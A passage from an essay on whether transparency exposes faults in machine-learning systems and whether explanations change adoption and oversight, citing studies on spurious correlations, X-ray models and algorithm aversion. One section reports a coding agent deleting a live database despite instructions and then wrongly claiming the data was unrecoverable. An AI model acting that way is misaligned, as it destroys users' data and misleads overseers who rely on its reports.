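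Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect this is because patients with any of these conditions get care earlier or more intensively. In an AAAS talk abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana adds that the rules learned in the 1990s did not cover chest pain or heart disease, and that the old neural network had probably learned these patterns without anyone noticing. If so, the original team was right to worry that the network had learned other patterns they could not see.

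This is strong evidence that accurate models can have dangerous faults, but the neural network's fault is an inference, because nobody inspected the network. It also never harmed patients, because the project never used it on them. The readable model did not mark asthma as an error, so someone had to know that the curve made no medical sense. Reading the model was less helpful when people lacked that knowledge. For example, the predicted risk jumps at about age 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not say whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently or the jump is an accident of the data.

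### Scores that fell when the setting changed

The asthma fault would have persisted at any hospital with the same treatment practices. Robustness faults appear when conditions change, and they can go unnoticed for years if a model's test data share the quirks of its training data.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found such a fault in an image classifier (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019). (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.) They compared a deep neural network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image. They tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images, using mean average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the right images above the wrong ones. The network was better overall,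 scoring 72.1% against 60.0%, but the two were almost level on horses, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

The researchers then made heatmaps showing which parts of each image contributed most to the answer. The network relied mostly on the horse and its rider. The older classifier often relied most on the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source. It no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, and it labelled a sports car a horse when they pasted the tag onto a picture of one.

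Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags. The held-out photographs also carried them, so a classifier that relied on them scored higher. The edited photographs show that the classifier used the tag, but there are too few of them to measure how far its 80.5% score would fall on horse photographs without tags.

The neural network had a fault of its own. Developers had padded the edges of photographs to make them square, and in pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, so the network learned to treat blue padding as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they examined heatmaps for all twenty categories by eye, and found it only when they sorted heatmaps into groups by computer.

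With medical images, the change of setting is often a move to another hospital. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the second figure is imprecise, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, 0.885, is well below 0.931.

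One likely reason is that the network used the hospital as a clue. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking the X-rays by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861. They also trained a network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for both institutions.

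Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each institution. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own held-out data. When one institution had ten times the rate of the other, the score on held-out data rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. They acknowledge that other differences between hospitals may also have contributed.

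A model can also fail despite a good AUC, because the AUC measures only how well it ranks cases. A system that decides alone also needs a threshold for acting. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The rankings held up fairly well. One network's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi on a slightly different set of findings.

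With thresholds set on NIH data, that network caught 42.4% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. For enlarged hearts, the rate fell from 40.9% to 13.6%. The network still ranked cases well for both conditions, with AUCs above 0.82. If Stanford had let the network decide alone using those thresholds, it would have missed nearly every case of edema despite its respectable AUC.

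Game-playing agents can fail after even smaller changes. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models* describes how one team in DARPA's explainable-AI programme trained an agent to play the arcade game Amidar, in which a player covers a board while dodging enemies. The agent played about as well as a person and seemed to make clever moves, such as turning into a side street at the last moment. The team wanted to generate explanations like "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would otherwise have gone straight on". To check such an explanation, they removed the enemy and watched what the agent did.

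The agent's reactions made no consistent sense, but the team spent a long time looking for bugs in the explanation software before they suspected the agent. They then tested it with fewer enemies or none, with parts of the board already covered, and with the player in a different place. Its score "plummeted" every time, although some of these changes made the game no harder. The team compared the agent to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule for choosing between moves.

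Agents handle unfamiliar situations better when they train in more varied conditions, and the learning method also matters. In CoinRun, a game designed to supply many different levels, agents trained on 10,000 variants with a method called PPO handled 90% of new ones. Agents trained with DQN, the method behind the Amidar player, handled 80%. When agents had to balance a pole from unfamiliar starting positions, those trained with PPO succeeded in 92% of tests and those trained with DQN in 82%.

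### An agent with real permissions

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted the live database of an application he was building with it. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission. When he asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty results from the database. It also wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it.

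Lemkin could see what the agent did and which instruction it broke, but the reason it did so is unclear. The remark about panic is text that a language model produced when asked for a reason, and no independent evidence confirms it. The same agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

An explanation before the deletion could have prevented it only if the agent had paused and someone had then read its reasons and refused. The experiment with Claude Code gives little reason to expect a refusal, since testers let most of the dangerous commands through. It would have been more useful to know in advance when the agent was likely to disregard an instruction, so that Lemkin could have denied it access to the live data. That would require a general account of how the agent behaves, which a reason for a single command does not provide. After the deletion, a faithful explanation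 would have helped the inquiry, mainly by showing what to fix.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the company would separate agents' development databases from live ones. Separating them limits the damage an agent can do, whatever its reasons. Inside Anthropic, an automated check had also stopped Claude Code's attempted deletions without anyone first working out why the agent attempted them.

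### Can explanations reveal a fault that nobody suspects?

Explanations produced after the fact helped uncover the source tag, but the people reading those heatmaps were specialists in them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* whether an ordinary engineer would find such a fault without knowing what to look for.

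The researchers deliberately created faulty models. In one experiment, they put a hospital's text tag on all the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to estimate bone age. In others, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background as the misleading cue, and they ran the same experiments on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To test each model, they added the cue to images the model had placed in other categories and measured how often its answer changed to the category associated with the cue. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

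Adebayo and colleagues then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of model, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. On tagged hand X-rays, the faulty model's heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. An engineer who already suspected the tag could have used them to confirm it. But the sound model's heatmaps also scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the ideal map, even though that model ignored the tag, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model relies on it. The methods did worse with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

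An engineer who does not suspect the tag may never examine a tagged image. On untagged X-rays, heatmaps from the faulty and sound models scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not reveal the fault. The lower scores suggest that the heatmaps differed, but an engineer normally has no sound model to compare with the faulty one.

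They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
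|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only one group clearly rejected the faulty model, and its members had both a warning and scores for named concepts, including the cue itself. Adebayo and colleagues read this as a failure of explanations. That is fair if the aim is to stop a bad model, but explanations did lower the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 among people without a warning. Among these people, heatmaps and concept scores left the sound model's rating at 4, while training examples made people doubt both models equally.

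Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They trained a second program to tell from an explanation whether the model behind it was faulty or sound. For each misleading cue, they trained the program on 140 models and tested it on 60 new ones. It was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps and 80% to 89% with influential training examples, compared with 50% for guessing. It was often right even on images without the cue.

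This reply changes the diagnosis more than the practical advice. The images were simple computer-drawn shapes, and the program had been trained on many labelled examples of models with the same fault. Someone must already have identified the fault to label those examples, so an engineer facing an unsuspected fault would have none.

*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) reports a more hopeful result. The researchers trained a program that recognises emotions in speech to rely on coughs they had added to its training recordings. Their explanations located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92, and they argue that this would reveal the problem to a developer who did not know about it. It might, since a cough is easy to hear and obviously irrelevant, but they did not test this on listeners. The explanation for a program trained on normal recordings also gave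 the cough some weight, much like the false alarms in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested the methods under harder conditions, using small datasets in which the misleading cue almost always appeared with the same category. The computer sorting of heatmaps that had uncovered the aeroplane padding worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke that pattern. Explanations were more useful for repair, where methods that used them to correct a faulty model generally did better than methods that did not. Yet four of the five repair methods needed labels to say which images contained the cue, so someone had to find it before the repair could begin. The exception, which generates altered images that change the model's answer and adds them to its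 training data, was also the most consistently effective.

Chapagai and colleagues asked whether a heatmap can warn an overseer that a particular decision is wrong. For each of 303,768 decisions by each network, they measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest rather than elsewhere on the X-ray. They then added this measure to a warning system based on the network's own confidence. The addition could not have raised the warning system's AUC by more than 0.011 at any hospital. In Hanoi it made the warnings for one network worse, because the pattern learned at the NIH was reversed there. That network's more concentrated heatmaps had accompanied slightly more errors at the NIH, but they accompanied fewer in Hanoi.

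In Hanoi, 56.6% of that network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half in which it was most confident reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with heatmaps most concentrated on the chest reduced it to 50.3%. Concentration is a crude summary of a heatmap, and a radiologist might learn more from seeing the whole heatmap. But a system that decides alone would use something closer to this crude automatic measure.

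### Which faults needed transparency?

The asthma rule is the clearest case of transparency exposing a fault that testing would have missed. The fault improved a model's score on every available test, and a test that could reveal it would have required withholding care from patients. People found it by reading the rule and knowing some medicine. The chest-pain pattern is the same kind of case, if Caruana and colleagues are right about its cause.

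Heatmaps also exposed the source tag and the aeroplane padding, but in these cases testing could have helped reveal the problem. The older classifier would probably have scored lower on horse photographs from another source. Someone would then have needed to find out why, and a heatmap is a quick way to do that.

More varied testing was enough to expose the drop in Indiana, the useless edema threshold at Stanford and the brittleness of the Amidar player, without anyone needing to understand the models. In the Amidar case, though, the team thought of the right tests because its explanations kept failing, so trying to explain the player was still useful.

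Some faults could escape both testing and explanation. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses networks that detected a viral infection on chest X-rays partly from the markers that label left and right. Heatmaps accurately highlighted these markers, but in the same way as they highlighted diseased lung. Most radiologists would know that a marker is not a symptom. But suppose the network relied on how staff had positioned the patient, and sicker patients lay differently at every hospital where anyone could test it. The network would pass every test, and even a perfectly faithful heatmap would not show that the clue was false. To find the fault, someone would have to look for an exception, such as a ward that images every patient in the same position, and they would do so only if they already suspected positioning.

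That example is hypothetical, and a fault that nobody can detect is hard to document. The deleted database may be a real case of the same problem. Nobody had a reliable account of the agent's reasons, and an agent that nearly always obeys instructions can pass many trials before it disobeys.

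## Does losing control keep people from using these systems, and do explanations change their minds?

Hidden faults give people a reason to be wary of opaque systems, but people may still be happy to use a system they do not understand, or may avoid one because it is expensive, hard to install or not useful to them. DARPA assumed that opacity limits adoption. Surveys and experiments can test that assumption, although many of them measure something slightly different.

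### The reasons firms give

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, regularly asks firms with at least ten employees whether they use AI, and in 2025, 20% said they did. Firms that have considered AI but do not use it can choose from eight reasons why. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) gives the results as shares of all medium-sized and large firms.

| Reason for not using AI, 2025 | 50–249 employees | 250 or more |
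|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| Data protection and privacy | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Missing or poor data | 6.5% | 6.9% |
| Incompatible equipment or software | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Cost | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| Ethical considerations | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Not useful to the firm | 2.1% | 1.6% |

Only 11.1% of firms of all sizes in the survey had considered AI and were not using it, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce. Only these firms were asked for their reasons, so the percentages for each reason are small as shares of all firms. Among the firms asked, 70.3% cited a lack of expertise, 53.6% legal uncertainty and 52.7% data protection. About 69% of firms neither used AI nor had considered it, and the survey did not ask them why.

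Eurostat's list of obstacles includes neither opacity nor loss of control. A lender that rejected a credit model because it could not explain the model's refusals might choose legal uncertainty, data protection or ethics, or might find that no option fitted. Only about a third as many firms choose even the ethics option as choose lack of expertise. The responses therefore show that other obstacles are common, but they are not evidence that opacity is rare.

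Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025 to see which obstacles go with low AI adoption. These need not be the obstacles firms mention most. Adoption was lower where more firms reported a mismatch between AI and their business, such as missing skills, missing data or no obvious use. This link grew stronger over time, while the link with legal, ethical and privacy concerns grew weaker. Cette and colleagues acknowledge that causation could run either way. Firms may discover that they lack skills only once they start using AI more. Yet among firms that had considered AI, the share citing data protection concerns rose from 48.8% in 2024 to 52.7% in 2025.

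In the United States, between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The bureau also asks businesses that do not plan to use AI why not. In North Carolina, the most common reason was that AI was "not applicable" to the business, followed by not knowing what AI could do, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Few European firms call AI useless, but Eurostat asks only firms that have considered using it.

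Individuals answer much as American businesses do. In 2025, a third of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had used generative AI in the previous three months. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports the main reasons the others had not: 64% felt no need to, 14% didn't know how, 9% didn't know the tools existed, and 7% cited privacy or security. The remaining 6% or so covers all other main reasons, including any unease about a system they could not follow.

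By early 2026, about 40% of EU citizens were using generative AI at least weekly, according to HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly*. These tools are as opaque as any in use, so opacity alone evidently does not keep people from using AI.

### Using a system without letting it decide

Businesses are much more reluctant to let a system's output take effect without seeing it first than to ask a chatbot for advice, which they can still read and ignore. The case for transparency concerns people who would have to give up that chance to review the output.

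EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42% of small and mid-sized companies in an EU survey published in October 2026 used AI or algorithmic management, meaning software that helps managers assign, schedule or assess staff. Ninety per cent said that people take the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. Forty-nine per cent of the companies did not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff.

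The same survey found that 50% of companies saw high costs as a barrier to wider use, 49% legal uncertainty and 48% a lack of expertise. Distrust of automated staff decisions is therefore about as common as the obstacles that are usually cited most, at least when companies are asked about it. The figure doesn't show what the companies distrust. They may think the systems are inaccurate or expect employees to object, and explanations would not necessarily help with either.

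American firms use AI in a similarly limited way. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 66% of firms using AI relied on it solely to augment workers' tasks. This is consistent with people holding back when a machine would take over, but some firms may also have no decisions worth automating. Firms often make little use of AI in any case. A European Central Bank study found that 70% of the euro-area firms it surveyed used AI but only 7% used it intensively, according to PYMNTS's *Only 7% of EU Companies Considered ‘Intensive’ AI Users* (2026).

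The same bank's consumer survey is one of the few in which control comes up explicitly. Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* reports that 44% of employed respondents used AI at work at least weekly in August 2026. Among those who used AI at work but got no more done, the most common complaint was the time spent checking and correcting the results, while others worried about keeping control. The complaint about checking supports the first step of the argument, that a system saves little labour while people still review its output.

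Coding agents are the main counterexample. As described earlier, experienced users of Claude Code stop approving each step, and some let it work alone for more than forty minutes. They had watched it work on their own projects and could still interrupt it, but nobody had explained the model's reasoning to them in a way they could verify. Programmers who choose to use a coding agent aren't typical of people facing automated decisions, but they show that experience and a way to intervene can be enough for people to rely on a system.

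### When people abandon an algorithm

Surveys record the reasons people give, which may differ from the reasons they act on. In experiments, researchers can offer people a choice and observe what changes it. Many of these experiments study algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than the alternative.

*Algorithm aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, introduced the term. In most of its experiments, participants predicted how well students would do on a business degree, then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Participants who had first seen the model's forecasts and how far off they were were less likely to choose the model, even when they had also seen it beat the person. People lost confidence in a model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

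Some intelligence workers similarly used AI less, or gave it up, after seeing it underperform, according to earlier research reviewed in *It is there, and you need it* (Simkute, Luger and colleagues, 2024). Abandoning a tool may be sensible if it is worse than the alternative, but in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments it was a mistake because the model was better.

In these experiments, seeing the model make errors changed people's choices, even though the model was equally opaque to everyone. An explanation would not have made the errors smaller, but it might have persuaded people that errors were unavoidable because nobody can predict a student's career exactly. The experiments did not test this.

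Logg, Minson and Moore found an apparently opposite result in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). Their participants made estimates, such as a person's weight from a photograph, and could revise them after receiving advice. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from people. The preference was weaker when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did.

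The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and in the basic experiments they made the final decision on every estimate. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to commit to one forecaster. People may welcome an algorithm's advice and still refuse to be bound by it, as in the European company survey.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people resist algorithms more for tasks they see as subjective or emotional, and when the advice affects high-risk decisions. People also suspect that an algorithm will overlook what is unusual about their case. A patient with a rare combination of illnesses might reasonably worry about this, and an explanation that mentioned the combination could reassure them. The same explanation would not reassure someone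 who thinks a machine should not make the decision at all.

### A little power to adjust

In *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tried giving people some control over an algorithm's forecasts. Participants forecast students' scores on a standardised test and could choose to use a statistical model they knew was imperfect. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles. In a second experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts by only two percentiles chose the model almost as often as those who could adjust them by ten.

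They apparently wanted some say in the result and cared little about how much they had. They had learned nothing about how the model worked, so transparency did not cause the increase in use. In DARPA's programme, too, letting users advise a self-driving car raised trust more than explanations alone did.

This remedy is awkward for anyone who wants an autonomous system. If a person can adjust each forecast before it is used, the system no longer decides alone, and the organisation saves less staff attention than it hoped. People's adjustments may also make the forecasts worse. Sele and Chugunova (2024), cited by Bohlen and colleagues, found that involving a human increased uptake but made decisions less accurate. Capping the size of each adjustment limits the loss of accuracy, and the results with a two-percentile limit suggest that a tight cap reduces uptake only slightly.

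### Forecasting bike rentals

None of these experiments shows whether people would still want to adjust a model if they could see how it worked. Bohlen and colleagues varied both conditions at once, so their study is the closest available test of whether transparency can replace control.

In an online study, participants forecast how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. They knew the time of day, type of day, weather, temperature, humidity and wind speed. The number could range from 0 to 1,000 and averaged 190. Participants could use a model, and they learned that its forecasts were off by 80 bikes on average. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to £5.

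The model was the same general kind as Caruana's pneumonia model, with one curve for each of the six facts. Half of the participants saw plots of all six curves, which showed, for example, how much a change in temperature adds to demand. The other half saw nothing about how the model worked.

Bohlen and colleagues also divided participants by how much control they had. One group could either use the model's forecasts unchanged or forecast without them. A second could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bikes if they chose the model. Both groups chose once, before the first of twenty forecasts, and those who refused the model never saw its output. A third group always saw the model's forecasts and could change them freely. After the researchers excluded 20 people who failed attention checks, 280 remained, including 180 in the two groups that had a choice.

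| Participants offered the choice | Number | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Could not adjust forecasts | 92 | 51.1% |
| Could adjust by up to 50 | 88 | 73.9% |
| Model's workings hidden | 83 | 60.2% |
| Model's workings visible | 97 | 63.9% |

The first two rows cover the same 180 people as the last two, grouped differently. Letting people make adjustments raised uptake by almost 23 percentage points, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003). Seeing the model raised it by less than 4 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.72).

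The experiment does not rule out an effect of transparency. A rough calculation from these figures gives a 95% confidence interval for its effect on uptake that runs from an 11-point fall to an 18-point rise, compared with a rise of 9 to 37 points for adjustability. Adjustability probably matters more, but because the intervals overlap, the experiment does not quite establish this.

Bohlen and colleagues report how often people chose the model for each factor separately, but not for the four combinations of factors. The most relevant comparison for giving up oversight is between people who saw the model's workings but could not adjust it and people who could do neither. The reported rates only loosely limit what this comparison could show, because anywhere from 33% to 77% of the first group could have chosen the model.

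They do give the average forecast error for all six groups.

| | Workings hidden | Workings visible |
|---|---|---|
| Could not adjust forecasts | 137.0 | 121.6 |
| Could adjust by up to 50 | 113.4 | 105.8 |
| Could adjust freely | 102.7 | 96.6 |

People who saw the model did better at every level of control, and the gap was widest for those who could not adjust it. More of them may have chosen the model, or the plots may have taught them enough to make better forecasts on their own. The difference might also be chance, since the overall effect of transparency on errors was not significant (p = 0.09). Bohlen and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting an effect that small would take 1,289 people. They found no sign that the effect of transparency on errors depended on how much people could adjust the model.

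Letting people adjust the model's forecasts improved accuracy mainly because more people then used the model. Their adjustments mostly made the forecasts worse. But 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had seen its forecasts, so some people can improve on a good model when they can compare their own judgement with it.

The experiment also tested a weak form of transparency. Participants saw the plots once, before they knew they would have to choose. The plots described the model in general and did not explain individual forecasts, and Bohlen and colleagues did not measure whether participants studied the plots. An operator who could ask why the model predicted 400 bikes for a rainy Tuesday might react differently.

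A bike forecast also raises few of the fears behind the argument for transparency. It cannot discriminate against an applicant or harm a patient, and the worst outcome for a participant was a smaller bonus. People had little reason to check the plots for improper or unsafe behaviour, so the result is little evidence of whether they would want such plots before letting a model refuse loans. Yet about half of the people who could not adjust the model chose not to use it. Some reluctance to hand over a task evidently does not depend on danger, although part of it may be confidence in one's own forecasts.

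Explanations had clearer benefits in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 213 people tried to tune a virtual egg cooker to produce a perfect soft-boiled egg. An AI system recommended settings, and participants adjusted them with sliders over up to five attempts. Explanations of which settings to change, and within what range, led to more successes in fewer attempts. They also improved comprehension and confidence, whether they were presented as charts, rules or plain text. These explanations were instructions people could act on immediately, unlike Bohlen and colleagues' plots. Participants kept full control, so the experiment shows that explanations help people work with a system, but not that people would let the system act alone.

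### What a correlation of 0.2 means

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, searched three databases for research published between 2017 and 2024. From 1,305 records, they pooled 90 studies with usable statistics and found a correlation of about 0.20 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. The estimate was nearly the same whether or not they allowed the true correlation to vary between studies.

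A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in trust that goes with variation in explainability, which is about 4% for a correlation of 0.20. If both follow a bell curve, someone who gets a better-than-average explanation has about a 56% chance of above-average trust, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

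The results behind this average also vary widely between studies. Based on the spread Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in any one setting could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4, so explanations may matter a good deal for some systems and hardly at all for others.

Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys or questionnaires, and the others used methods such as interviews and observation. Someone who rates a system as highly trustworthy may still not let it act alone. Correlations also don't show which factor causes the other. People who already like a system may rate its explanations as clearer, in which case better explanations would raise trust by even less than the correlation suggests.

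The low figure may be consistent with explanations working well. Atf and Lewis quote a remark by Cynthia Rudin and colleagues that interpretable models can create distrust as well as trust, because they let people judge whether trust is deserved. If good explanations raise trust in sound systems and lower it in faulty ones, the two effects will partly cancel out in an average, and a defender of transparency should expect a weak correlation. That weak correlation would still be bad news for anyone hoping to use explanations to sell a product.

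Who built a system can matter more to people than how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped develop a tool that showed their personal carbon emissions. The residents appreciated detailed accounts of the data and calculations, but these had little effect on whether they intended to use the tool. They trusted it largely because they believed researchers had made it, not a company seeking profit.

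### Do people understand doctors any better?

People who reject an algorithm as a black box are usually comparing it with a human, whose decisions they may understand less well than they think. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge tested this with skin cancer diagnoses in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (2021). People felt they understood a doctor's diagnosis better than an algorithm's. When asked to explain how each reached its decision, they lost more confidence in their understanding of the doctor than of the algorithm. Much of the difference had been an illusion, perhaps because people assume that a doctor thinks roughly as they do.

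The illusion affected people's choices. They were less willing to use an algorithm partly because they felt they understood it less, and a short explanation of how it worked made them more willing. In a field test with online advertisements for a skin-cancer app, explaining the algorithm's method also attracted more interest. This is some of the best evidence that explanations can change minds. It doesn't contradict the bike experiment, because that experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect and involved a task where people had no doctor to compare the model with.

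The explanations worked by making people feel they understood the algorithm, but people can feel that way without being able to predict any of its decisions. A simple but inaccurate explanation might increase uptake just as much. Cadario and colleagues' result therefore supports the claim that explanations increase uptake, but it does not show whether the added reliance is warranted. It also shows that people hold algorithms to a standard that doctors do not meet. However, patients can question a doctor and hold the doctor responsible for the answer, and either might be a good reason to prefer a doctor.

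### Tools that experts left unused

Experiments give participants a working system and a simple choice, but people in a workplace may have neither. Simkute and colleagues studied a natural-science research centre where scientists were collecting more data than they could process by hand, yet made little use of AI software that the centre's staff had developed to process it. They interviewed five people from the development side and five doctoral researchers, and asked the researchers to demonstrate the software.

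All the researchers observed in the study struggled with the command line, where users type instructions instead of clicking on buttons. One called the software "absolute hell to try to install". Another had large amounts of biological data but had not been able to extract anything from it. Instructions were missing, out of date or impossible for non-programmers to follow. Researchers said they would adopt a tool if it had easy installation and clear documentation.

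The developers had assumed that scientists would know more about computing, or that someone else in each team would install the software. They also described their tools in technical terms and expected scientists to discover the uses by experimenting. The scientists first wanted to know what a tool could do for their project, and were willing to spend time on it once they saw how it applied.

These ten interviews come from one organisation, which Simkute and colleagues chose because adoption there was low, so the interviews cannot show how common such problems are. The tools also analysed data for scientists rather than making decisions for them. Control matters more in other professions they discuss. Experienced weather forecasters felt that automation made them passive and cut them off from their preferred way of analysing data. Medical staff were unwilling to adopt tools that seemed to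 threaten their clinical autonomy, but also tools whose clinical value was unclear.

The research centre's problems resemble MYCIN's more than the ones DARPA set out to solve. Physicians in 1981 ranked explanations first and ease of use far lower, but the scientists who abandoned this software did so because of problems with installation and manuals. They would have seen an explanation of the model's reasoning only after getting the program to run.

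## Do explanations help people catch wrong decisions?

Explanations sometimes persuade people to use a system, but an overseer also has to notice when the system is wrong. Trust questionnaires do not measure whether people notice errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Agreement rates do not measure error detection either, because someone who agrees with everything gets a perfect score. Researchers therefore increasingly measure appropriate reliance, the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

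*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) shows why more trust in an AI isn't always an improvement. Doctors diagnosed a series of patients, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis, and could then change their own. After each case, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. When the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% otherwise. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they kept their own diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

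### The accuracy of a person and a system together

Suppose a system recommends an answer, and a person either accepts it or works the case out alone. The system is right with probability p. The person accepts right advice at rate a and wrong advice at rate b. Someone who rejects right advice may still arrive at the right answer, with probability h. Someone who rejects wrong advice finds the right answer with probability k. Then

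team accuracy = p[a + (1 − a)h] + (1 − p)(1 − b)k

The first part covers the cases the system gets right. The second covers its errors, which the person must both reject and correct.

In a hypothetical case, a system is right 90% of the time, with h = 0.8 and k = 0.6. Without explanations, the person accepts 95% of its right advice and 70% of its wrong advice. With explanations, the person accepts 99% of the right advice and 90% of the wrong advice.

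| Out of 1,000 decisions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 855 | 891 |
| Right advice rejected, right answer found anyway | 36 | 7 |
| Wrong advice rejected and corrected | 18 | 6 |
| Total right | 909 | 904 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 70 | 90 |

The person now accepts 98.1% of all advice, up from 92.5%, and would probably report more trust if surveyed. But accuracy has fallen from 90.9% to 90.4%, and the person corrects only a third as many errors.

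The formula also gives the condition for an explanation to help. If it changes a by Δa and b by Δb, accuracy changes by

p(1 − h)Δa − (1 − p)kΔb

which here is 0.18Δa − 0.06Δb. Acceptance of right advice must therefore rise by more than a third as much as acceptance of wrong advice. It started at 95%, so it can rise by five points at most, and any explanation that raises acceptance of wrong advice by more than 15 points must do harm. A person who accepted all the right advice and none of the wrong would bring accuracy to 96%.

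Average accuracy can also rise while oversight gets worse. If the system were right 99% of the time, the same change in acceptance would raise accuracy from 98.2% to 98.9%, but the person would again correct only a third as many errors. The gain in accuracy would not justify this if the remaining errors included the dangerous ones. Assessing oversight therefore requires measuring how often people accept wrong advice, separately from average accuracy.

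Most experiments on this question use advisory systems, which leave the final decision to a person. The results are still relevant to autonomous systems, because someone who can veto a decision has to make the same judgement with less prompting. People may also review a sample of a system's decisions before letting it run alone.

### One bedroom, three bathrooms

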